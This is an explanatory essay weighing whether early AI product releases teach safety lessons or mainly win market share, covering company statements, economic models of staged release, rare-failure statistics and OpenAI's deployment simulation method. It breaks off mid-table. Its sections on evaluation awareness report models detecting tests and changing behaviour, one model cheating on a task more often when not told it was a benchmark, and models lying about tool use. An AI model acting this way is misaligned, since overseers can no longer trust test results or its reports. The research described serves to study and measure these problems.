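# Does releasing AI products early buy safety lessons or mainly market position?

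## What is the safety argument for releasing AI products early?

Early release means releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) system to the public with known or suspected faults that more work might have found or fixed. Several companies that build chatbots defend this on safety grounds. They argue that people who use a system for real tasks run into faults that its makers' tests miss, and that the makers can correct those faults while AI is still weak enough for its mistakes to be survivable. Critics answer that companies release early mainly to win users, money and data, and that they could have learned most of the same lessons more cheaply.

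### From training to release

A chatbot starts as a language model, a program that a developer trains on an enormous amount of text to predict how a passage will continue. The developer then trains it further, on examples and on ratings of its answers, to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Because nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, the developer can't check it by reading the code and has to try the model to see what it does.

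Pre-release testing covers all the checks a developer makes before the public can use a system. The developer scores the model on fixed sets of questions or tasks. There is also red-teaming, in which people or other programs try to make the system misbehave. Large developers usually publish a system card with each model, a document that reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

Developers can expose an AI system to users in stages before releasing it to the public, starting with internal use by their own staff. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model that OpenAI had trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

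The next level is restricted release, in which the developer gives the system only to chosen outsiders. Google was testing Gemini 3.5 Pro with partners in July 2026, after the model missed a June launch, according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). Previews and gradual rollouts are the level above that. Google runs a preview programme for business customers, which it renamed from Gemini Alpha to Gemini Beta in July 2026, and the new name took up to 15 days to reach everyone (Google, 2026). A slow rollout counts as a staged release only if the developer releases one system in steps, by model size or number of users, and somebody checks the results at each step and can cancel the next.

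At full public release, anyone can sign up, and the developer starts to see production traffic, the real conversations and tasks that users bring. Some developers go further and publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy can then run or alter the model, and the developer can no longer withdraw it.

All software ships with faults, so "early" has to mean that the developer knew of a failing, or had reason to suspect one, and could have done more work that might have found or fixed it. A chatbot's release is not early just because it sometimes states falsehoods that no known method would prevent, but it is early if the maker cut red-teaming short by a month. The time before release matters little, since a company can hold a model for half a year without working on it and still release it early.

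### How the companies justify release

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that is smarter than humans across the board, as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If that is right, a developer makes the next system safe by learning from the present one, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI therefore argues for iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of systems and applying the lessons from the use of each to the next. The company used to expect AGI to arrive at one discontinuous moment. On that view, all developers could do was practise for the moment by treating weak systems with outsized caution, which is the reason OpenAI gives for at first withholding its language model GPT-2.

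OpenAI set out most of this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, three months after the launch of ChatGPT. It argued that releasing weaker versions first reduces the number of situations in which humanity has "one shot to get it right". Expert predictions about AI had mostly been wrong, it said, so trying things and quickly correcting mistakes would work better than planning in a vacuum. OpenAI also gave two other reasons, that society gets time to adapt and that people get the benefits, and either could justify a release that taught the company nothing. Neither is a safety lesson, which is a finding about how a system fails or is misused that could reduce harm if somebody acted on it.

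The safety argument supports releasing AI in small steps more clearly than it supports releasing it early. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview soon after ChatGPT appeared that the most responsible course was to put the technology out "very gradually", so that people and institutions could get a feel for it (*Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*). In April 2023, Greg Brockman, a co-founder of the company, suggested that developers could release successive checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model from a single training run, instead of infrequent major upgrades (quoted in Willison 2023). But a company could release in very small steps and still test each one until it found nothing more to fix. The case for early release also depends on the claim that waiting yields little because the important failures appear only in use.

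Altman made that claim most bluntly in a January 2025 Bloomberg interview, saying of AI's risks that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". Keegan (2025), in *Altman*, presented the remark as an answer about misuse, such as using ChatGPT to develop bioweapons. The fuller quotation in *OpenAI #10*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), shows that Altman was talking about longer-term risks. Asked whether his view of the dangers had evolved, he said that cybersecurity and biology might bring serious problems in the short term. He then turned to future systems of "incredible capability", whose risks are hard to imagine or model, and made the remark about those. This is a stronger claim than saying that chatbot users can teach a company about chatbot misuse, because it concerns dangers that the systems of the day did not yet pose.

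OpenAI has since softened the "only" in that claim. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) still counts iterative deployment among the most important things OpenAI has worked out, but says it is not meant to be the company's "only safety strategy". He also foresees periods when OpenAI and others must solve serious problems before anyone proceeds. In its longer statement, OpenAI says that instead of fully releasing a riskier model to the public, it may limit the model to trusted users or release only tools that the model has developed.

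Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, offers a different argument. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it says that safety researchers need to work on the most capable models, because some dangers may arise only near human level and some safety methods work only on large systems. The evidence it describes comes mostly from training and evaluating models, and very little of it from users. Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and began deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. It is uncertain what this delay achieved. In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter credited Anthropic with forgoing the investment and publicity of an earlier launch. Another guessed, with about 30% confidence, that word of Claude had reached OpenAI anyway and had helped prompt ChatGPT.

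Developers that need frontier models for safety work have a reason to sell them, since the models are expensive and customers help pay for them. On this reasoning, revenue supports safety work even if the company learns nothing from its customers. The other part of the argument is about competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, warns that if one developer paused to put protections in place while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet. Companies could use this argument to excuse a lot, and some people think they already have. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early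 investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models, and that it later released models it described as advancing the frontier.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has sounded more reluctant. Weeks before ChatGPT came out, he advised against "moving fast and breaking things" (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*), and he likened some colleagues to experimentalists who do not realise they are holding dangerous material. He told the Guardian in August 2025 that, given the choice, he would have kept the technology in the laboratory for longer. In May 2026, while still chief executive, he came closer to OpenAI's position when he described the coming year of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, as "a little bit like a practice run" for AGI (Axios, 2026, *DeepMind CEO*). But he also welcomed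 the US government's tentative moves towards mandatory testing before release. In its *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026), Google combines "bold" ambition with a promise to deploy systems responsibly from the start. It emphasises care before release and benefits afterwards, and gives little weight to lessons from users.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a newer argument for speed in September 2026. He wrote that the best reason he saw for training much smarter models quickly was the need for defences against other AI, but warned that this must not become an excuse for recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026). The argument may be right, but it doesn't depend on users, so it cannot be evidence that developers learn anything from early release.

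### Five premises

Taken apart, the argument from learning needs all of these to be true of a given release:

1. Public use reveals failures that pre-release testing misses.
2. No smaller exposure would have revealed them.
3. The company acts on the lessons.
4. The lessons carry over to stronger systems.
5. The lessons are worth the harm that people suffer while the company learns them.

The safety argument for early release depends on users finding failures that testing would miss. If testing would have found the same failures, the company has gained some weeks by having its users do its testers' work. The premise is hard to deny in general, because a test contains only the situations that somebody thought of. Tests may also be getting less reliable. Anthropic's policy accounts for models that can increasingly detect and manipulate testing, and a model that recognises a test may behave better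 than it would with real users, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. These general points don't settle a particular case, because a chatbot's users may have found something that no tester could have anticipated, or something that any competent tester would have looked for in the first week.

The companies say least about what they could learn by exposing a model to fewer people. OpenAI concluded that its trouble with the long-running model "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The episode did show that use can reveal what tests miss, but the failures appeared in limited internal use, so it is also evidence that a company can sometimes learn from use without releasing to the public. A defender of public release has to point to failures that appear only with more people than a company employs, or with different people, such as the malicious, the very young or the distressed.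 If a smaller exposure would have revealed the same failures, the wider release added risk and customers but no safety lesson.

Companies can fail to act on what they learn from early release. A company that records a failure but doesn't fix it has exposed its users to the problem without using the lesson. It can also act too narrowly, by patching each fault and launching the next model on schedule regardless. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi supports iterative deployment at present, but only if developers use it partly to decide when to stop. That is a stricter test than companies usually set themselves, and a fair one, because developers learn little from a release if nothing they find could persuade them to wait.

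Releasing AI products early may make today's chatbots safer even if the lessons don't apply to later models, and that would be worthwhile. But the larger claim, that early release helps people prepare for AGI, depends on those lessons applying to later models. OpenAI acknowledges that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and how far they apply is disputed.

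Finally, the harm from an early release must not outweigh what the developer learns from it. Otherwise the release wasn't worth it, even if the lesson was real, the company acted on it, and it carries over perfectly. Besides the obvious harm to users, OpenAI's 2023 essay lists empowering malicious actors, social and economic disruption, and accelerating an unsafe race. OpenAI wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the balance shifted. Much depends on whether the developer can still switch the system off, which it can do with a chatbot on its own servers but not with published weights. Even thezvi, a critic, guesses that iterative deployment has so far been good for safety on net, despite driving the race forward.

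### The rival account

The opposing claim is that companies release AI products early to gain users, revenue, data and investment, and that the safety lessons are a by-product. If so, a company would have launched at about the same time even if it had expected no safety lessons, and would have waited if it had expected no commercial gain. A critic who holds this view can still accept that companies learn from their users and that executives are sincere when they talk about safety.

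The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* points out how well OpenAI's newer view of safety fits its commercial strategy. By itself, that fit is weak evidence against the safety argument, since a convenient argument can also be true. Motives are hard to determine even from testimony. Altman has recalled staff telling him that launching ChatGPT was a bad decision and that it was not ready; he replied, by Keegan's account, that they had something they did not appreciate. "Not ready" could mean unsafe or merely unimpressive, and the "something" could have been a chance to learn or a product people would want. User data is similarly ambiguous, because the conversations that show a safety team how a model fails also show a product team what keeps customers coming back.

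Much of the disagreement comes from using evidence about one question to answer another. What the company intended, what it learned, and whether the lessons justified the downsides are separate questions. A firm that launches only to beat a rival may still discover a dangerous failure that nobody had foreseen, while one that launches in good faith may learn only that people like the product. thezvi holds that ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off a surge of spending on language models, brought OpenAI capital and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. Even if all of that is true, it doesn't show why OpenAI launched ChatGPT or what the company learned.

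Judging whether an early release is worthwhile also requires comparing it with a realistic alternative. This is usually releasing the same model three months later or to only ten thousand people, and seldom never releasing it. The safety benefits of early release are only the lessons that the alternative would have missed or provided too late, and they have to be weighed against any harm that the alternative would have avoided.

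## When does learning from use justify releasing sooner?

Economists have modelled the choice between releasing a technology now and releasing it later or to fewer people. Four of these models bear on AI. Their recommendations differ, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how people find out that a technology is harmful.

### If knowledge comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagined an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be heading for a "disaster", meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. Write μ for the probability that people put on a disaster, given that none has happened so far. If one is coming, it arrives at a constant rate λ, so every quiet year is some evidence that it isn't coming at all. Bayes' rule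 gives the speed at which the belief changes:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In their numerical example, the belief μ starts at 20% and λ is 5% a year. μ falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and to about 3% after 40.

It pays to wait for that fall because some sectors won't be able to switch back. A sector that is using the new technology when disaster strikes gets stuck with it with probability η. A planner who cares about everybody should therefore switch a sector only when

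extra output now > μ × λ × η × (loss if the sector gets stuck).

As μ falls, the right-hand side shrinks and more sectors pass the test, beginning with those where the damage would be smallest. In the example, half of all sectors get stuck, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Adoption is slower for the faster-growing technology because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows along with capability, and because a short delay takes little away from a very large future benefit. When the damage is smaller than the benefits, faster growth becomes a reason to adopt sooner. In either case, private firms adopt earlier than the planner would, because each counts only the damage it will bear itself.

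The model's belief equation doesn't include how many people use the technology, so society would learn just as fast if nobody used it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, and they leave learning from early adoption to future work. Because the model assumes that use teaches nothing, their result can't count against the companies' claim that they learn from users. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, made this point about an earlier version of the paper, arguing that early adoption may help people learn, especially if they adopt selectively, and that this strengthens the case for speed. The model also concerns how much of an economy uses AI over several decades, which is a different question from whether a company should launch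 a chatbot in March or June.

### If knowledge comes only with use

In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) instead assumes that people discover harm only by using the technology, and generally favours faster adoption.

The model in Gans's January 2024 draft has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses what share x of potential users gets an AI system. Full use brings a benefit b in each period, but if the system is harmful, it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner thinks the system is harmful with probability μ, and multiplies second-period payoffs by a discount factor δ, below 1, because they come later. If the system is harmful, the first period exposes the harm with probability x, so the planner learns nothing without a release and can find out for certain only by releasing to everybody.

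Suppose that the planner releases to everybody and can withdraw the system afterwards. The first period is worth b − μd on average. In the second, the planner withdraws a harmful system and gets zero, or keeps a harmless one, which has probability 1 − μ, and gets b. Full release beats no release if

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0.

Collecting the terms in μ gives b(1 + δ) > μ(d + δb), and so

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

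Gans's draft prints d − δb in the denominator of the release threshold, which doesn't follow from its own objective. With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, the correct threshold is about 0.39 and the printed one about 0.61, so a planner using the printed formula at μ = 0.5 would make a release worth −0.55. The general point still holds after the correction. Without learning, release would be worthwhile only when μ was below b/d, which is 0.25 here. Learning raises the risk that a planner should accept to 0.39. Below 0.25, the planner should release even if there is nothing to learn.

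Now let μ be 0.3, which falls between the two thresholds:

| Choice in the first period | Value |
|---|---|
| Release to everybody, withdraw if harmful | +0.43 |
| Release to everybody, with no way back | −0.38 |
| Best partial release, with no way back | −0.07 |
| Release to nobody and learn nothing | 0 |
| Wait, while a test without users gives the same information | +0.63 |

The first value combines an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period with an expected gain of 0.63 from the second. If the planner can't undo the release, the expected loss of 0.2 recurs in the second period, and the total is 1.9 × −0.2 = −0.38. At these numbers, releasing to only some people doesn't make an irreversible release worthwhile. Under the draft's formula for partial release, the planner would release to about a third of users, but that formula also doesn't follow from the objective.

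When a release can't be reversed, small changes in μ can change the best choice. At μ = 0.28, a permanent release to about 42% of users is worth 0.03, slightly better than no release, because good news in the first period would justify expanding in the second. At μ = 0.2, a permanent release to all users is worth 0.38, but starting with about 69% of them is worth 0.43. These results illustrate Gans's general finding that, for technologies nobody can withdraw, the chance to learn should make an optimist slow down and may make a pessimist start sooner.

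The +0.43 also depends on the planner withdrawing a harmful system. A company might instead keep it running because customers depend on it, or patch the fault and hope that is enough. With these numbers, release breaks even only if there is at least a 47% chance that the company would withdraw a system it had found to be harmful. Reversibility therefore depends on more than technical control over the servers. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which may remain in use even if pupils turn out to learn less with them.

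The last row of the table weakens the case for early release. If a test without users is as informative as release, the planner avoids the expected first-period loss by waiting. Even a test with a 75% chance of exposing the harm, if the harm exists, would be worth as much as releasing to everybody. Gans calls testing without users "lab learning" and doubts that it can reveal many of the harms that worry people. According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary from Economic Policy, the journal that published the paper, he thinks it is hard to assess misinformation, disruption to education or the replacement of workers without real deployment. People change their behaviour in response to a technology, and laboratory tests capture only the direct effects. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and still change how people behave once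 everybody uses it.

That is persuasive for harms to society at large, but less so for a fault in a particular product, such as a model that helps with a dangerous request when a user rewords it, because a tester can reword requests too. The social harms also take years to appear, so launching three months earlier would let us learn about them at most three months sooner.

The companies don't mention that, in Gans's model, a society that has prepared well for harm has less need to experiment early. Spending to soften the harm, for example on cybersecurity or tools against misinformation, lowers d, and learning by release becomes less valuable because there is less damage to avoid. Gans also does not treat the model as an argument for launching everything widely. In a newspaper column, Gans (2024) called for more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, and for ways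 to make AI adoption more reversible.

### How many users does a lesson take?

Small experiments look poor in Gans's model because he assumes that learning rises in a straight line with use. Releasing to 1% of users gives a 1% chance of exposing the harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assumed a curve instead. If n people use the system in the first period, the chance of getting useful information is

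(n/κ)^α

until n reaches κ, the smallest number of users that makes the information certain. (The paper writes μ₁ for the number of users, which has nothing to do with the probability μ above.) The exponent α is between 0 and 1. The smaller it is, the more of the learning comes from the first few users.

| Users, as a share of κ | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 10% | 1% |
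| 10% | 63% | 32% | 10% |
| 50% | 87% | 71% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When α is 0.2, releasing to the full sample instead of 1% of it exposes a hundred times as many people but makes learning only two and a half times as likely. The size of κ matters just as much. If 1% of users were enough to reveal the harm with certainty in the worked example, releasing to them first and to everybody later would be worth 0.628. That is almost the same as the perfect test without users, and well above the 0.43 from releasing to everybody at once. Altman's "ship product and learn" would still be right then, but the company would need to ship to very few people at first.

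No single α or κ describes a whole product, because some failures are rarer than others. If a fault occurs independently in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in m conversations is 1 − (1 − p)^m. If the fault occurs in one conversation in a thousand, a 95% chance of seeing it takes about 3,000 conversations. A one-in-a-million fault takes about 3 million, which is a lot for a trial with invited users but very little for a popular chatbot. More trial conversations don't help if the fault appears only with people the trial leaves out, such as children. Even with a million users, a company learns little about a fault that nobody reports and no monitoring catches.

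Guerreiro and colleagues use the curve to compare what a developer would do with what society would want. Each user brings in revenue but may also harm other people, and the developer bears a share of that harm. Suppose a user is worth $20 to the company and causes an expected $30 of harm, $5 of which falls on the company. The company gains $15 per user, so it releases to everybody at once. Society loses $10 per user and would rather start with a limited test to find out whether the harm is real. A developer that bears none of the harm never has a reason to run such a test, provided that people will pay for the product. A developer that bears all of the harm can still skip the test if it optimistically believes the harm is $3 rather than $30.

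In the model, developers who do run a limited test include more people than society would want, because they underrate the harm to each extra participant and expect more from the eventual release. A large trial therefore isn't necessarily a sign of caution. After the test, a developer withdraws the product only if its own share of the expected harm exceeds what customers will pay, so it keeps selling in some cases where the results would have persuaded society to stop. If customers also overlook harm to themselves, such as the loss of skills they no longer practise, they overpay, and the developer keeps selling in even more of these cases.

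A tax equal to the harm done would fix this if developers and regulators agreed about the risks, but an optimistic developer expects a small tax bill and releases anyway. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour a two-step rule: the regulator first limits an uncertain system to a test group, then approves it or orders its withdrawal based on the results. They say it once seemed implausible that a firm would restrict a release to learn about risks to society, and they cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release that began in April 2026, as a sign that firms will.

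When release is irreversible, the model gives the second period no weight. A test then has no value, so the regulator allows the systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbids the rest. Gans's version handles this case better, because a company that can't recall a system from its first users can still decide not to give it to more.

### A limit on speed

In practice, people learn from both time and use. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both. In the model, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period, and it learns more as the scale rises and as time passes at a given scale. The two can interact, because a side effect may become visible only at large scale and after enough time. The firm can raise the scale but never lower it. It is also more willing to take risks than society, because it escapes part of the harm if the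 technology turns out badly or takes an outsized share of the gains if it turns out well.

The regulator knows no more than the firm, and usually less, and it doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what the firm wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo first work out what the regulator would do if it controlled the technology and had only its own information. This gives a maximum scale for each date, which changes as new information arrives. The regulator then forbids the firm to exceed the maximum and charges it nothing for staying below. Because the maximum applies at each date, it limits how fast the firm can scale up.

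Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy guarantees society a better result than the cap, however the firm learns and however much it likes risk. If the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't do better than control the technology itself, and the cap achieves the same result. If the firm knows more and chooses to stay below the cap, society can trust that choice, because the firm likes risk more than society does and anything bad enough to make it hold back would make society want to hold back too. They also prove that, when there are finitely many possible scales, the cap is the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would still want to carry out later without having committed to it in advance.

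A staged release, with its steps and checks, has a similar structure. But a company that sets its own steps corresponds to the risk-loving firm in the model, so the proof gives no reason to trust the speed it chooses. The theory also doesn't determine how high the cap should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo think, with hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems was premature, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. Someone who disagrees with them could accept every theorem and still set a much lower cap.

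They also describe a benefit of waiting that doesn't depend on learning. Safety research, new laws or other defences may make a dangerous technology safe, and this may be harder once the technology is widely used. That weakens the case for early release even where users are the only source of lessons. But the assumption that use can never be scaled back is too strong for a chatbot on its developer's own servers, and it may make early use look more dangerous than it is.

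### Rivals

None of the four models includes competing AI developers. Acemoglu and Lensman give each sector one representative firm, Gans uses a single planner, and the other two models each have one developer. This omission is serious because competition is one of the companies' main reasons for not waiting.

Competition could change the answer. A company that may lose customers for good by waiting will release earlier than any of these models predicts. Society gains less from a delay if the same people use a rival's product with the same faults. Competition may also make a release harder to reverse, because the first company to withdraw a popular feature loses users to its rivals. But a company can learn from a rival's mistakes without exposing its own users to them, which is a reason to go second. Gans argues that when lessons spill over between countries, each country experiments less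 than would be good for all of them together. By that logic, an early launch could benefit the whole industry if the company publishes what it learns. Marginal Revolution adds rival nations with "less aligned" values to the case for speed, and Guerreiro and colleagues point to newer work on international competition, which their own model leaves out.

Even without a model of the race, we can check which assumptions fit a given product. To judge reversibility, we can look at how long a company takes to withdraw or change a system after it finds a serious fault, how often it has done so, and how much harm continues afterwards. To measure the learning curve, the company would need to record when it first saw each fault and how many people were using the system then. If it had seen most of the serious faults by the time it had ten thousand users, it would have had reasons other than safety lessons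 for adding the next ten million.

Part of working out who bears the harm is comparing what users and bystanders lose with what the company pays in damages, fines and lost sales. Limited liability caps what the company pays, and the worst harms are the most likely to exceed that cap. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies. If they succeed, a company will bear more of the smaller losses itself, and there may be nobody able to pay for the largest ones.

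## What can public use reveal that testing cannot?

Public use can expose problems that tests miss. These include rare failures, failures triggered by questions the testers didn't think of, and failures that a model avoids in testing because it detects the test. They also include attacks invented after the tests were run and harm that builds up over months or across a society. Developers can now find some ordinary failures before release, though, by replaying old conversations with a new model.

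### Rare failures

A tester needs about 3/p conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in a share p of them. The chance of missing the failure in m conversations is (1 − p)^m, which is about e^(−pm) when p is small and falls to 5% when pm is ln 20, or about 3. For the same 95% chance, a tester needs about 300,000 conversations if the failure occurs once in 100,000, and about 30 million if it occurs once in 10 million. A tester who ran only a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of seeing the rarer failure.

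By the same rule, if m conversations contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/m. A model with a perfect score on 1,000 questions could still fail in about one of every 333 conversations.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that safety tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of questions, while popular models answer billions a day. At a billion answers a day, a failure that occurs once in 10 million answers happens 100 times daily. This is the simplest argument for public use, since no test team writes the 30 million realistic questions it would need to have a good chance of catching such a failure.

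But a tester can learn more from a question than whether the model passes or fails once. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimated the probability that a given question would draw out a bad answer, even when the first answer was harmless. They asked the same question many times, or read the probability of a particular answer directly from the model. They then took the highest probability, q, among n questions and found that −log(−log q) rises roughly in a straight line with log n, so testers can use a small sample to estimate q for a larger one.

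In a made-up example, the worst of 100 questions succeeds 1 time in 10,000, and the worst of 1,000 succeeds 1 time in 1,000. Written as powers of ten, these odds are 1 in 10^4 and 1 in 10^3, so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another quarter with every tenfold increase in questions. The worst of 10,000 questions would then succeed about 1 time in 180, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 time in 50.

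Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Over a wider set of comparisons, their forecasts for the single worst question were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. These forecasts are crude, but a developer could use them to distinguish failures that will probably appear in the first week from those that may never appear.

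The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, and another model wrote the questions. The method also depends on future users asking the same kinds of question as those in the sample. Jones and colleagues suggest building the sample from earlier usage or a small beta test.

Testers can also search for rare failures directly. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for producing realistic transcripts in which a model shows some chosen behaviour. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which samples the model until it produces some real examples and then trains it further on those. Because the baseline needs those examples first, the 3/p problem still applies to very rare behaviour.

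### Questions that users don't ask

A large test can still mislead if its cases differ from those in use. Epic, which makes hospital record software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the tool ranks a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked the tool on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and found an AUROC of 0.63. The tool missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

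By then hundreds of hospitals were using the tool. But the check needed only one hospital system's past records, so somebody could have run it before any doctor relied on an alert. Data from real hospitals exposed the weakness, and wide release was just one way to get such data.

Chatbot developers deliberately widen the mismatch by choosing difficult questions to stress the model. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts set, for example, consists of real user messages that previously caused trouble. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compared results on that set with what happened in ChatGPT across four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). On extremism, the difficult prompts gave an unsafe rate of 0.0% for every model. In ChatGPT, the rate per 100,000 replies went from 0.1 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. The prompts may well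 have shown that the models safely handled the extremist requests OpenAI knew about, but they did not show that the problem was growing.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can undermine even a large test with well-chosen questions. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the same AUROC scale that Epic used. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

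Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked. During ordinary work, a model may not consider whether it is being tested, or may do so without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six models with published weights. In each model, this activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of this awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which outputs would show it. Developers who search a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests will therefore miss some of the awareness.

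It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. The International AI Safety Report found that some models can tell tests from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly (reported in AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it. When peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

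*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models it studied made worse decisions in OpenAI's safety tests than in similar real situations. Telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for changed the results a lot, and a false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. So a model may do badly on a safety test because it has misunderstood the test's purpose, and a company that trusted the result would hold back a model that is safer than it looks.

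Developers don't always publish enough to show whether testing makes a model look better or worse than it is. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit. The card gives little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. cheema is right that this matters more than the percentage, because without it a reader can't tell whether to trust the model more or less than its test results suggest.

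Real use avoids the problem because there is no test to recognise. More realistic tests also reduce it, and the most realistic inputs available are messages that real users have already sent. Researchers writing on Transformer Circuits Thread turned a model's internal activity into written explanations. These mentioned suspicions of a test more often on test transcripts than on real traffic, and less often when the researchers made the test inputs more realistic.

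### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, built a method on this idea and called it deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Pick recent conversations with the current model at random, cut each one off after a user's message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
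4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the grading instructions, and count how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of the three earlier models. OpenAI removed identifying information and included only people who let it use their data to improve models. The study excluded business customers, outside developers, coding agents and conversations with attached files. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about tool use.

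Deployment simulation did well at predicting large changes. It got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the real rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least 1.5 times from one release to the next. The Challenging Prompts got 7 of 13 (54%), about what guessing would get. Three of their six misses were on extremism, where they registered no change. Deployment simulation's lead narrowed when small changes were included, to 20 of 27 against 16 of 27. Its forecast rates were usually close too. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times.

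The models also rarely identified the replayed conversations as tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Some of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users informally testing ChatGPT or asking for help with school assignments. The model's reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test 26.8% of the time in tests for scheming, but less than 0.02% of the time in real and replayed conversations.

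### Where the forecasts failed

The simplest rival forecast is that nothing will change. Before GPT-5.4 came out, Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that deployment simulation would beat this assumption. It didn't (p = 0.66). Its forecast was better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 show why, in cases per 100,000 replies:

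| Misbehaviour | If nothing changed | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
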